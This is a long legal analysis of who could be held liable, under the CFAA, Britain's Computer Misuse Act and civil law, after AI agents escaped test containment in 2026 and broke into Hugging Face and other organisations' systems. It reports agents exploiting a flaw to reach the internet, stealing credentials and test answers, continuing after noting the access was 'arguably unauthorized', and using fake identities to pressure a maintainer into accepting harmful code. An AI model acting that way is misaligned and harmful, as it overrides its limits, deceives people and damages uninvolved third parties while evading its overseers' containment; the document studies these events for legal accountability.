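# Legal responsibility when an AI agent breaks the law during testing

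## The test incidents of 2026 and who might answer for them

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was putting the agents through an evaluation, a test of what a model can or will do that is often run before release. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. An employee who did the same thing could be prosecuted, but no law treats an AI agent as an offender, so responsibility has to fall on a company, a person, an outside tester, a public body or nobody.

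Evaluations of this kind are routine. The developer, meaning the company that made the model, needs to know how good the model is at hacking before deciding how to release it. A typical test hides a piece of text on a practice network and instructs the AI agent to break in and fetch it. The evaluator runs the test and may be the developer, a contractor or a public institute. It often switches off the safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring that developers put around released models, because the test would otherwise mostly measure the filters. Containment, meaning the measures that keep an AI agent under test away from outside systems, is then nearly the only protection for everybody else.

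Three organisations disclosed failures of this arrangement between 21 July and 4 August 2026. At OpenAI, the AI agents broke through the containment, while at Anthropic a mistake had left a gap in it. The UK AI Security Institute had opened its own containment on purpose.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing several models, chiefly an internal research model that it never meant to release. According to the technical report it published in August, the AI agents ran without the safeguards of its released products, in an environment cut off from the public internet. They could install software packages through one internally hosted JFrog program, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it and used it to reach the internet. Once online, they looked for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited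 amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, presents the episode as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own test. How OpenAI made the connection is in dispute. When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said its own security team had discovered the activity, and the later technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July that led staff to Hugging Face credentials the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November,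 says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. The difference could matter in court, where a company that catches its own failure looks more careful than one that hears about it from the victim. On either account, the break-in had been over for about a week by the time OpenAI made the connection. Some OpenAI staff had also seen signs of trouble from May onwards, which bears on what a court would treat the company as having known.

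OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest break-in was in April. All six runs used a test environment from Irregular, an outside contractor. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies it did have access, and neither company knew. Anthropic had turned off its usual filters and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. In the worst case, the fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and the AI agents got into a database holding several hundred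 rows of that company's data. In another, an AI agent published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to go further. The remaining break-in followed a scan of roughly 9,000 targets. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that other organisations have developed. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately turned on and the developers' filters turned off. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used several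 invented online identities to press the project's human maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although the agents had targeted people with deception. It also admitted that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

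More disclosures followed. Meta had disclosed an incident by 24 August, when LawAI, an institute for law and AI, co-hosted a discussion of the incidents. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that let a model reach the internet and hack another company, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Google made a similar disclosure in September. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 third parties about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The later cases included government websites, among them an Australian Medicare portal. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times.

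Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warned clients in August against treating the first three incidents as one kind of event, because each came from a different failure and needs a different remedy. Liability should also be considered separately for each incident.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, on its own models | Anthropic, on its own models, in an environment from Irregular | AISI, on other organisations' models |
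| Was internet access intended? | No, apart from controlled software downloads | No, and neither company knew it was on | Yes |
| Which safeguards were off | The filters and automatic review that protect released models | Filters and monitoring; safety training stayed | The developers' filters against hacking |
| Who found out | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced the activity to its test days later | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | AISI, within four days |
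| Who was harmed | Hugging Face; the AI agents also got into four accounts on other services | Three organisations with no connection to the test | Nobody, as far as AISI could find; a maintainer and others were targets |

### Conduct, mental element and causation

In the United States, Britain and Australia, a serious crime normally has several elements, and the prosecution must prove all of them against the same defendant. The defendant must have done what the law forbids (the conduct) with the state of mind the offence requires (the mental element, or *mens rea*). If the offence includes a result, such as damage to a computer, the conduct must also have caused it.

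The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, grades states of mind into four levels. A person acts with purpose, or intent, when they want the result. They act with knowledge when they are aware of what they are doing or practically certain of what will follow. They are reckless when they are aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligent when they fail to take the care a reasonable person would, whether or not they were aware of the risk. Convictions are easier for offences that require only recklessness or negligence, but most hacking offences require purpose or knowledge.

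The state of mind also has to exist at the time of the conduct. Nobody can be guilty of what the AI agents did on 11 July because of something OpenAI worked out on 20 July, but OpenAI can no longer claim not to have known it when it runs its next test.

Of these elements, the incidents show plenty of conduct and even something that looks like a guilty mind. OpenAI published a fragment of one AI agent's written reasoning during the attack on Hugging Face that says "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion went on. In Anthropic's worst case, the model identified the company it was attacking as real in all four runs, but this did not make it stop. A prosecutor would use such notes as evidence against a human hacker. But these are the outputs of a model, and the law can only convict people and organisations. As far as anyone has shown, the people who started the tests had no thought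 of breaking into Hugging Face or the other victims.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long accounts of what happened at OpenAI, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (reported in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). That is true, but the replacement introduces a person whose state of mind a court can examine and an employment relationship that has long allowed courts to hold the employer responsible for the worker's wrongs. When an AI agent committed the act, a prosecutor has to look elsewhere for a state of mind and for a basis for holding the company responsible.

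Legal responsibility probably does not depend entirely on what the AI agent understood. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that the agent's understanding could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but that it does not settle any legal question of intent. In AISI's case, AISI cannot say when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A prosecutor in that case would also have difficulty because the worst actions failed, which makes them attempts. The crime of attempt generally requires that the defendant intended the complete offence, and no human did.

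Causation has two parts. The factual part is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the developers have supplied much of the evidence on this themselves. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI reports that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. So the decision to test without safeguards made a difference in both cases, though other factors may have too.

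The legal part of causation is harder. The link between conduct and harm must be close enough to hold someone responsible, and another person's free, informed decision in between will often break that link. For example, a man who leaves a ladder in his garden does not commit burglary when someone else uses it to break in next door. An AI agent came between OpenAI's staff and Hugging Face, and it did something that resembles deciding. But if the agent is not a person in law, a defendant can hardly rely on its choices as those of an independent person. The chain of causation would then run back to whoever launched the test. Courts have very little precedent on this point. Foreseeability will probably be the most important factor, and the California Attorney General already pleads that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

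### Crimes and civil wrongs

A crime is a wrong against the public. The state prosecutes it, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and asks for punishment. A civil wrong is usually against a particular party, who sues for compensation or an order to stop and needs only to show that their case is more likely than not. One break-in can be both. In practice, the two differ most in the mental element. Many civil claims need only negligence, and some rest on strict liability, which needs no proof of fault.

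The official US response has followed that division. The Associated Press reported on 24 September that the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would meet that description on the known facts. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, took a broader position, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks the criminal law. Some legal experts in the same ABC News report thought any criminal case would face an extremely high burden.

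A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in late September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, contrary to the state's Unfair Competition Law (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

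Governments can also bring civil actions, as California has done against OpenAI. In its civil case, the state does not have to prove that anybody at OpenAI meant to break into anything. It wants an injunction, the surrender of gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Counting each of 80 losses of control would bring it to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the claim under the statute that sets these penalties concerns misleading statements, and counting the people who received them would produce a very different total.

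Another possible claim is breach of contract, which Lowenstein Sandler thinks may be the most immediate one when an AI agent violates a platform's terms of use. GitHub, the code-hosting site where AISI's AI agents set up false identities, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms. Breach of contract generally requires no guilty mind, but there must be a contract, and it is not obvious who agreed to GitHub's terms when an AI agent opened an account in an invented name.

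The victim's own conduct also counts differently in civil and criminal law. Some of the systems in Anthropic's incidents had weak passwords, which might reduce the damages in a negligence claim. They would not be a defense in a criminal court, just as an open window does not excuse a burglar.

### Why the AI agent is not a defendant

Criminal and civil statutes prohibit certain acts by a "person". In American federal law the word ordinarily covers individuals and a list of organisations such as corporations and partnerships, and British and Australian statutes define it similarly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States hacking statute, has its own definition, which ends with the words "legal or other entity". Although that phrase is broad on its own, it follows a list of firms, colleges, banks and government bodies, so the natural reading is that it covers similar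 organisations.

Judges have been reluctant to extend such terms to software. When Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming an AI system as the inventor, the UK Supreme Court, a US federal appeals court and the full Federal Court of Australia all ruled against him because their patent laws required a human inventor. Patent law is very different from hacking law, but the obstacle is much the same, because the statute specifies the kind of being it applies to and a program doesn't qualify.

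In practice, an AI agent also cannot pay damages, because it owns nothing, and a court has no way to summon it. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, which is about as close to imprisonment as a model can get. But OpenAI did this as a precaution, on its own authority, and could reverse it at any time. Legislatures created legal personality for companies and could in principle do the same for AI, but that would not settle whether punishing an AI could serve any purpose.

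In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for another, called the principal, and the principal is often legally responsible for what the agent does. An AI agent shares only the name with a legal agent. Lotz quotes the law group's case against OpenAI as being that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". This would be close to a textbook rule if they were legal agents, but they are software, so the group has to establish that OpenAI is responsible for what they do.

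### The candidates

Most people would name the developer first, because it trained the model, usually chose the test, and has money. California's complaint names two OpenAI entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add defendants later. A company can commit crimes, but it acts only through people, so an offence with a mental element raises the question of whose state of mind counts as the company's. The case against the developers is weaker in the AISI incident because neither of them ran the test. Anthropic and OpenAI made the models that misbehaved, and AISI had permission, as a trusted testing partner, to disable the models' filters.

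Individual staff can have the knowledge or intent that many crimes require, so anyone who configured a run, decided that the safeguards could come off, or handled the alerts could in theory be a defendant. But each seems to have known only a small part of what was happening. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic knew of a break-in while it was going on.

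An outside evaluator may have had more control over what failed than the developer. Irregular supplied the environment in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and a court would want to know which company had undertaken to check the connection. The public account does not make that clear. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is good engineering practice but falls short of a legal admission. In the same sentence, it attributed the incidents to many factors.

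AISI ran the only one of the three evaluations with deliberately open internet access, and it is the hardest of the operators to prosecute. It is part of the British central government, which in law is the Crown, and the Crown is generally immune from prosecution unless Parliament has provided otherwise. But the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the Crown for civil wrongs that its servants commit.

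The software supplier, JFrog, is the least likely candidate, though not an absurd one. Without the flaw in its program, the AI agents would have had to find another way out. OpenAI reported a different flaw in the same program to JFrog on 6 July, and two days later the agents were back on the internet through the program. In its defence, JFrog could point out that it supplied a tool for storing and delivering software packages, and that OpenAI made this tool part of the containment for agents that were good at finding flaws.

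If the claims against all of these parties failed, Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's review would each pay for their own clean-up. Two of those three learned that they had been victims only because Anthropic told them.

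## Hacking laws and the requirement of intentional access

The obvious charge for breaking into Hugging Face's servers is hacking, which in the United States falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to the official text on GovInfo, the act's broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the offender acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000. A court would fine a company instead.

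Several of these elements are easy to prove against whoever is responsible for the OpenAI incident. A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice covers nearly every computer on the internet. The AI agents also obtained information. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, reprinted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

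Authorisation depends on whether the computer's owner had barred the person from entering it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because his department's policy limited what he could use the database for, not whether he could enter it. A year later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorised access.

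Hugging Face's production servers were closed to outsiders, and the AI agents used stolen credentials to get in. A computer with a weak password is also closed to outsiders, so the organisations in Anthropic's review have the same protection. AISI's worst case is different, because anyone may join GitHub. The AI agents' false accounts broke GitHub's terms of use, but after *Van Buren* that was probably not unauthorised access. A prosecutor would have to check AISI's other 18 actions one by one.

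The remaining requirement is that the defendant "intentionally accesses" a computer. An AI agent is not a person under the statute, so a human or company must have both accessed the computer and intended to do so.

The original 1984 statute said "knowingly". In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in the main offences. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as when a person stumbles into somebody else's files, and that the access must be the person's conscious objective.

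The requirement of intentional access makes a case against the laboratories very difficult. The people who launched the tests intended to break into practice systems that they had every right to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one target to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But that rule requires an intent to commit a crime, and a tester who sends an AI agent against a practice machine has none. In Anthropic's worst case, staff believed that the target company was fictional and the network was closed, which is close to the kind of mistake the committee wanted to protect.

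Many of OpenAI's critics have accused it of carelessness. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models got out because "someone left the door open", and that Congress should regulate how laboratories run their tests. She may well be right about regulation, but carelessness is almost a defence to the CFAA's access offence, because the offence requires intentional access.

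### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread itself across the internet. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction under the CFAA in *United States v. Morris* (1991), which is still the closest thing to a precedent for an experiment that went wrong.

Morris wanted to show how weak computer security was. He designed the program to enter as many computers as possible unnoticed, and he released it from MIT to hide his part in it. He did not want the computers to fail, but he badly underestimated how often the program would copy itself onto machines it had already entered, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, which arrived too late because the network was clogged. The clean-up cost each site between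 $200 and more than $53,000. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The provision in force at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby damaged information or kept others from using them, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the harm, so the government had to prove he meant to cause the harm. The court held that it applied only to the access, mainly because of how the wording had changed. The 1984 version had "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version had "intentionally" only before the access. The court admitted that some remarks in Congress supported Morris's reading. Congress has since split the provision into several offences. One covers reckless damage, but it also requires intentional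 access.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network. The court disagreed because he had built the program to enter computers where he had no account. A laboratory with an ordinary Hugging Face account would lose that argument for the same reason.

Morris's program selected the individual computers it entered, and the court did not treat that as a difficulty. It was enough that Morris intended the program to enter other people's machines. So a developer can't avoid liability under the CFAA merely because the software selected the target.

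This gives some force to Schneier's question in August about why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, when the Morris worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab." The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes the same comparison and calls the 1988 incident an accident.

Morris released the worm onto outside machines on purpose but misjudged how much trouble it would cause there. The court held that he did not need to intend that trouble. OpenAI's case differs because it misjudged whether its AI agents would get into other people's computers at all, and a defendant must intend that access.

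Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, take a harder line against the laboratories in *AI Gone Rogue*. They point out that Morris's program did its damage without further direction from him, and conclude that a CFAA case is possible whether one blames a rogue AI or human hubris. This seems wrong for the access offence, which requires intent, because no human intends a rogue AI's access and overconfidence is only carelessness. Their argument is stronger on recklessness, and they accept that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

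A prosecutor could try to argue that OpenAI's case resembles Morris by pointing to warning signs that some of its staff saw before the attack. Suppose an employee had restarted the test while practically certain that the AI agents would break into somebody's servers. The Model Penal Code would treat that certainty as knowledge, but Congress replaced "knowingly" with the stricter "intentionally". A jury might still infer intent from such brazen conduct. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there did this.

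The other case that Cohen and colleagues rely on is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), from a federal trial court in Georgia. Porsche had sent a remote software update that damaged a customer's car, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. This was a civil claim at an early stage, where a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so it's weak authority for a criminal trial. But it suggests that a company can "access" a computer through software it sends, even if no employee operates it directly. However, Porsche intended the update to enter the car, and only the damage was unintended, as with Morris.

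### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent ruling on who accesses a computer when an AI agent is used came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant that can find and buy things for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of the Amazon store, sued in November 2025, and won an injunction in March 2026. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

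When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, identifies this as the fact that decided the case.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court took to mean a person or a company. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Since the tool could not be what accessed Amazon, and Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with the site, it was the user who accessed it.

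Amazon had a favourable precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The new panel answered that the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook. The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people conspirators or accomplices for asking an AI agent to do their shopping.

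On 10 September, the full Ninth Circuit denied Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is still preliminary. It concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the claims continue in the trial court. The panel also said it was not creating general rules for AI agents and acknowledged that more autonomous designs might lead to a different answer.

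### When no user chose the site

No one in a laboratory's evaluation plays quite the same part as Perplexity's shopper, but the simplest way to apply the ruling is to treat the evaluator as the user. OpenAI set the task, started the AI agents and ran them on its own infrastructure, with no customer in between, so if the agents were a tool, they were OpenAI's. The panel did not decide whether a company's control over an AI agent could mean that the company itself accessed a computer, and Ropes & Gray warn that the result may differ when an agent contacts outside servers without going through a user's device. If OpenAI is treated as the user, the ruling in Perplexity's favor makes it easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers.

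OpenAI's lawyers could read the decision the other way. The shopper had sent the Assistant to Amazon, and the court relied on this. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI litigation, quotes the court's observation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user. Nobody sent OpenAI's AI agents to Hugging Face. If access requires a person to direct the tool to the site, nobody accessed Hugging Face's servers, even though Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions by the attacker. The rule of lenity supports this argument. But the argument would give computer owners less protection the more autonomous the software is, and a court would probably try hard to reach a different conclusion.

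In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Jeff Wu thinks that the location of the software is a poor test, because AI agents increasingly run on their makers' servers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. The maker should normally share the user's permission to be on the site if the agent was carrying out the user's task, but needs its own permission if the agent was serving the maker's separate interests.

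Wu's proposal works well for shopping, but in OpenAI's test the user and the maker were the same company. The AI agents' task was to do well on a hacking test, and they spoiled the test by stealing the answers. They therefore abandoned OpenAI's task without taking up anyone else's, a situation the proposal doesn't address. Wu does accept that any intent has to come from a human, since present AI systems "do not have intentions in the way that humans do".

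AISI's incident most resembles *Amazon v. Perplexity*. AISI set the task and opened the internet connection, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models. If the models ran on the developers' servers and AISI's machines made the outside connections, the developers were in Perplexity's position and AISI was in the shopper's. By the same reasoning, whether Anthropic or Irregular accessed the victims' systems in Anthropic's own incidents might depend on whose machines made the connection. That would be an odd result, because whose machines made the connection has little to do with which company should have noticed that the network was open.

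Whichever company accessed the computer, the prosecution must still prove that it did so intentionally. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the access was intentional, but the question would have been easy because Perplexity's shoppers wanted to be on Amazon. The table compares the three decided cases with the three sets of tests.

| | Who set the program going | Who chose the computers it entered | Did that person or body want it to enter outside computers? |
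|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* | Morris | The program | Yes |
| *Bowen* | Porsche | Porsche | Yes |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The shopper | The shopper | Yes, through the shopper's own account |
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | The AI agents | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | The AI agents | No |
| AISI's test | AISI | The AI agents | It wanted them to use the internet, but not to break in |

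California's computer-access law may be easier to satisfy than the CFAA. It covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed as well as one who accesses it, and its main access offence requires knowledge, whereas the CFAA requires intent. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under this law too, for the same reasons, but in an evaluation there is no separate user to hold responsible. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a law group, sued OpenAI under this statute in September. It wants an injunction to keep OpenAI and its AI agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for damages, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". The group would still have to show that OpenAI knew what it was causing.

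### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

The British equivalent of the CFAA is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, a rule the American court assumed in *Morris* but the British Act states explicitly. It is therefore no defence that the software selected the target.

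But the access the defendant intended must itself be unauthorised. AISI's staff intended their AI agents to attack a practice target. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies the same problem with a section 1 charge on OpenAI's facts. The firm suggests that the law may have a gap, because the Act does not clearly cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then causes harm.

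Two other sections of the Act do mention recklessness. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness about the damage is again enough, and the maximum sentence in the most serious cases is life imprisonment. Both sections treat causing an act as doing it, which would help a prosecutor attribute an AI agent's actions to the person who launched it.

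Both sections also require the defendant to know at the time that the act is unauthorised, so neither covers a tester who believes that the AI agent is still attacking practice machines. But if AISI's staff had watched the AI agents attack outsiders and let the runs continue, they could no longer have said that they did not know.

Australia's Criminal Code leads to the same result. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to cause access to restricted data and to know that the access is unauthorised. Intent and knowledge would be hard to prove against a laboratory whose AI agent unexpectedly accessed the Medicare portal during a test.

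### How federal authorities read the law

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026, Federal Register) on 2 June, before any of the incidents became public. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to cases under the CFAA and two fraud statutes in which people use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". The order expressly covers people who use AI agents to get at data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

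An executive order can set which cases prosecutors bring first, but only Congress can change the elements of a crime. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate this order's effect when they warn that companies that test AI agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order applies to people who access computers "illegally", so a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access. The relevant section of the order is titled "Protection Against Criminal Actors", which also suggests that the White House had in mind people who use AI to commit crimes, not laboratories that lose control of a test.

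FBI director Kash Patel also focused on intent when he spoke to Congress about pursuing people who build models for crime. He presented this as a question of resources, so his remarks are better evidence of the FBI's priorities than of its view of the CFAA. As a reading of the statute, they would be too narrow, since somebody can build a model for good reasons and then use it to hack. Patel also said it would be wrong to punish people who "created something lawfully and then a criminal took it and changed it", ABC News reported. That doesn't describe these incidents either, because OpenAI still had possession of its models when they attacked Hugging Face.

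Attorney General Todd Blanche's broader promise to investigate leaves more room for a case, though in making it he didn't say whether he thinks any laboratory has committed a crime. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July, before it knew who was behind it. No federal charge was public when a Senate subcommittee discussed the incidents on 30 September, and the case California brought against OpenAI in November was civil.

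## Recklessness: knowing the risk and running the test anyway

A laboratory that believes its AI agents are attacking practice machines does not intend to hack anyone, but its staff may still run the test knowing that the agents could get out. Criminal law calls this recklessness. It is less blameworthy than intent but enough for many serious crimes, and it is closer to what OpenAI's critics accuse the company of.

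### What makes a risk reckless

Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, people act recklessly when they consciously take a substantial and unjustified risk, and ignoring that risk is a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation (*Model Penal Code*, UMKC law school's online selection). Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation, but not awareness of the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) uses the word "recklessly" without defining it, but the Supreme Court has used a definition much like the Code's for other federal crimes.

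Since *R v G* (2003), a defendant in English law has been reckless about a result only if they know it might happen and, given what they know, it is unreasonable to take the risk. In that case, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised this could happen, but the jury convicted them because the test at the time was what a reasonable man would have realised. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed their appeals. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a page of case reports, the judges thought that someone who genuinely fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but does not deserve a conviction for a serious crime.

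This test is still easier for prosecutors to meet than the American one, because the risk need not be substantial and taking it need not be a gross deviation from normal behaviour. Australia falls in between. Its Criminal Code borrowed its definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, as the Attorney-General's Department explains. It kept the requirement that the risk be substantial but dropped the requirement of a gross deviation.

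Under the American definition, recklessness therefore depends on whether there was a substantial risk, whether the defendant was aware of it, whether taking it was unjustified, and how far taking it departed from ordinary conduct.

The social value of safety testing mostly affects whether the risk was justified. A surgeon may operate knowing that the patient has a one in five chance of dying, if the patient would probably die without the operation, but a driver who took the same chance with a pedestrian's life to save a minute would be committing a crime. The laboratories have a good argument that their risks are justified, because nobody can find out how well a model hacks without letting it try to hack something.

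However, a test's benefit can justify a risk only if the benefit depends on taking that risk. If an evaluator could have learned just as much with the connection closed, or with somebody watching, the importance of the test does not justify leaving the connection open and unwatched. A court should compare the test with a safer version of it, rather than with running no test.

The defendant must also have been aware of the risk of the particular harm that the offence covers. A prosecutor would have to show, for example, that someone knew the AI agents might damage other people's computers. Knowing that models sometimes misbehave, as everyone who works on AI does, would not be enough.

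### Reckless damage under the CFAA

The CFAA has a recklessness offence, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that a laboratory might commit it by telling a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switching off its safeguards, and leaving it some connection to the internet. A prosecutor could call that "a reckless disregard of a known risk".

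This is a plausible description of recklessness. Switching off the safeguards is normal in these tests and can't amount to recklessness by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the containment may not hold. Oddly, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fits the description best, because it was the only organisation that deliberately left internet access open.

The argument is difficult to make because recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model jury instruction, lists intentional access and reckless damage as separate elements, and the government must prove both beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that reasonably doubted whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers would have to acquit, however reckless it thought the company had been.

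The neighbouring offences in GovInfo's text of the act do not solve this. One applies to people who knowingly send out a program or command and intend it to cause damage, and it doesn't mention access. Another applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and cause damage and loss, even by accident. So a prosecutor always has to prove that the defendant intended either the access or the damage, and on the known facts the laboratories intended neither.

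Recklessness mostly affects the sentence under the CFAA's offence of accidental damage. Someone who breaks into a computer on purpose and causes damage and loss is guilty whether or not they were reckless. Recklessness raises the maximum for a first offence from one year in prison to five if the offence also caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 or damage to ten computers within a year.

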